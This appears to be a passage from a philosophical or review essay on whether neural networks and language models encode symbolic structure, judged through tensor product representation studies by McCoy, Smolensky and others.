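Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that human-like thinking needs some form of symbol processing. The results also count against Marcus's claim that designers have to build symbol processing in, since nobody built it into Llama. Defenders of the implementation view can claim these results as support only if they drop Fodor's requirement that a complex symbol physically contain its parts, because tensor products do not meet it.

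McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. One reason is that about one edit in ten fails, which would not happen in a true symbol system. The other is the rise from 71% to 96% in the table. They think the full stop's vector has a noisy symbolic structure, and that the formula does better because it provides a clean version. A simpler explanation is that the formula, which receives the sentence's words and their positions, may supply details that the model's own vector has lost. They would still be right about the arrangement, since the reconstructing network learned it from the real vectors, but the size of the gap is weak evidence that the structure is noisy.

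One objection is that the method finds the structure it assumes. The researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves, and used 3,771 roles in the code task. Their formula can also imitate any of the main vector symbolic methods, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, a similar formula explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent sentences, but the lower bound for ordinary language models was only 60%. The best evidence against the objection is that the wrong formulas failed and the method worked on unseen combinations, neither of which the method guarantees.

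Another result fits the view of Griffiths and colleagues that symbols mainly describe the problem a network has to solve. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which made the original order irrelevant, the formula that ignored order worked fairly well. The networks seem to represent structure largely to the extent that the task requires it.

McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple symbolic program could perform every task they studied perfectly. Much ordinary language is only partly regular, and neural networks handle it better than any known symbolic program. The researchers have not yet tested whether tensor products also describe a model's vectors for that kind of language.
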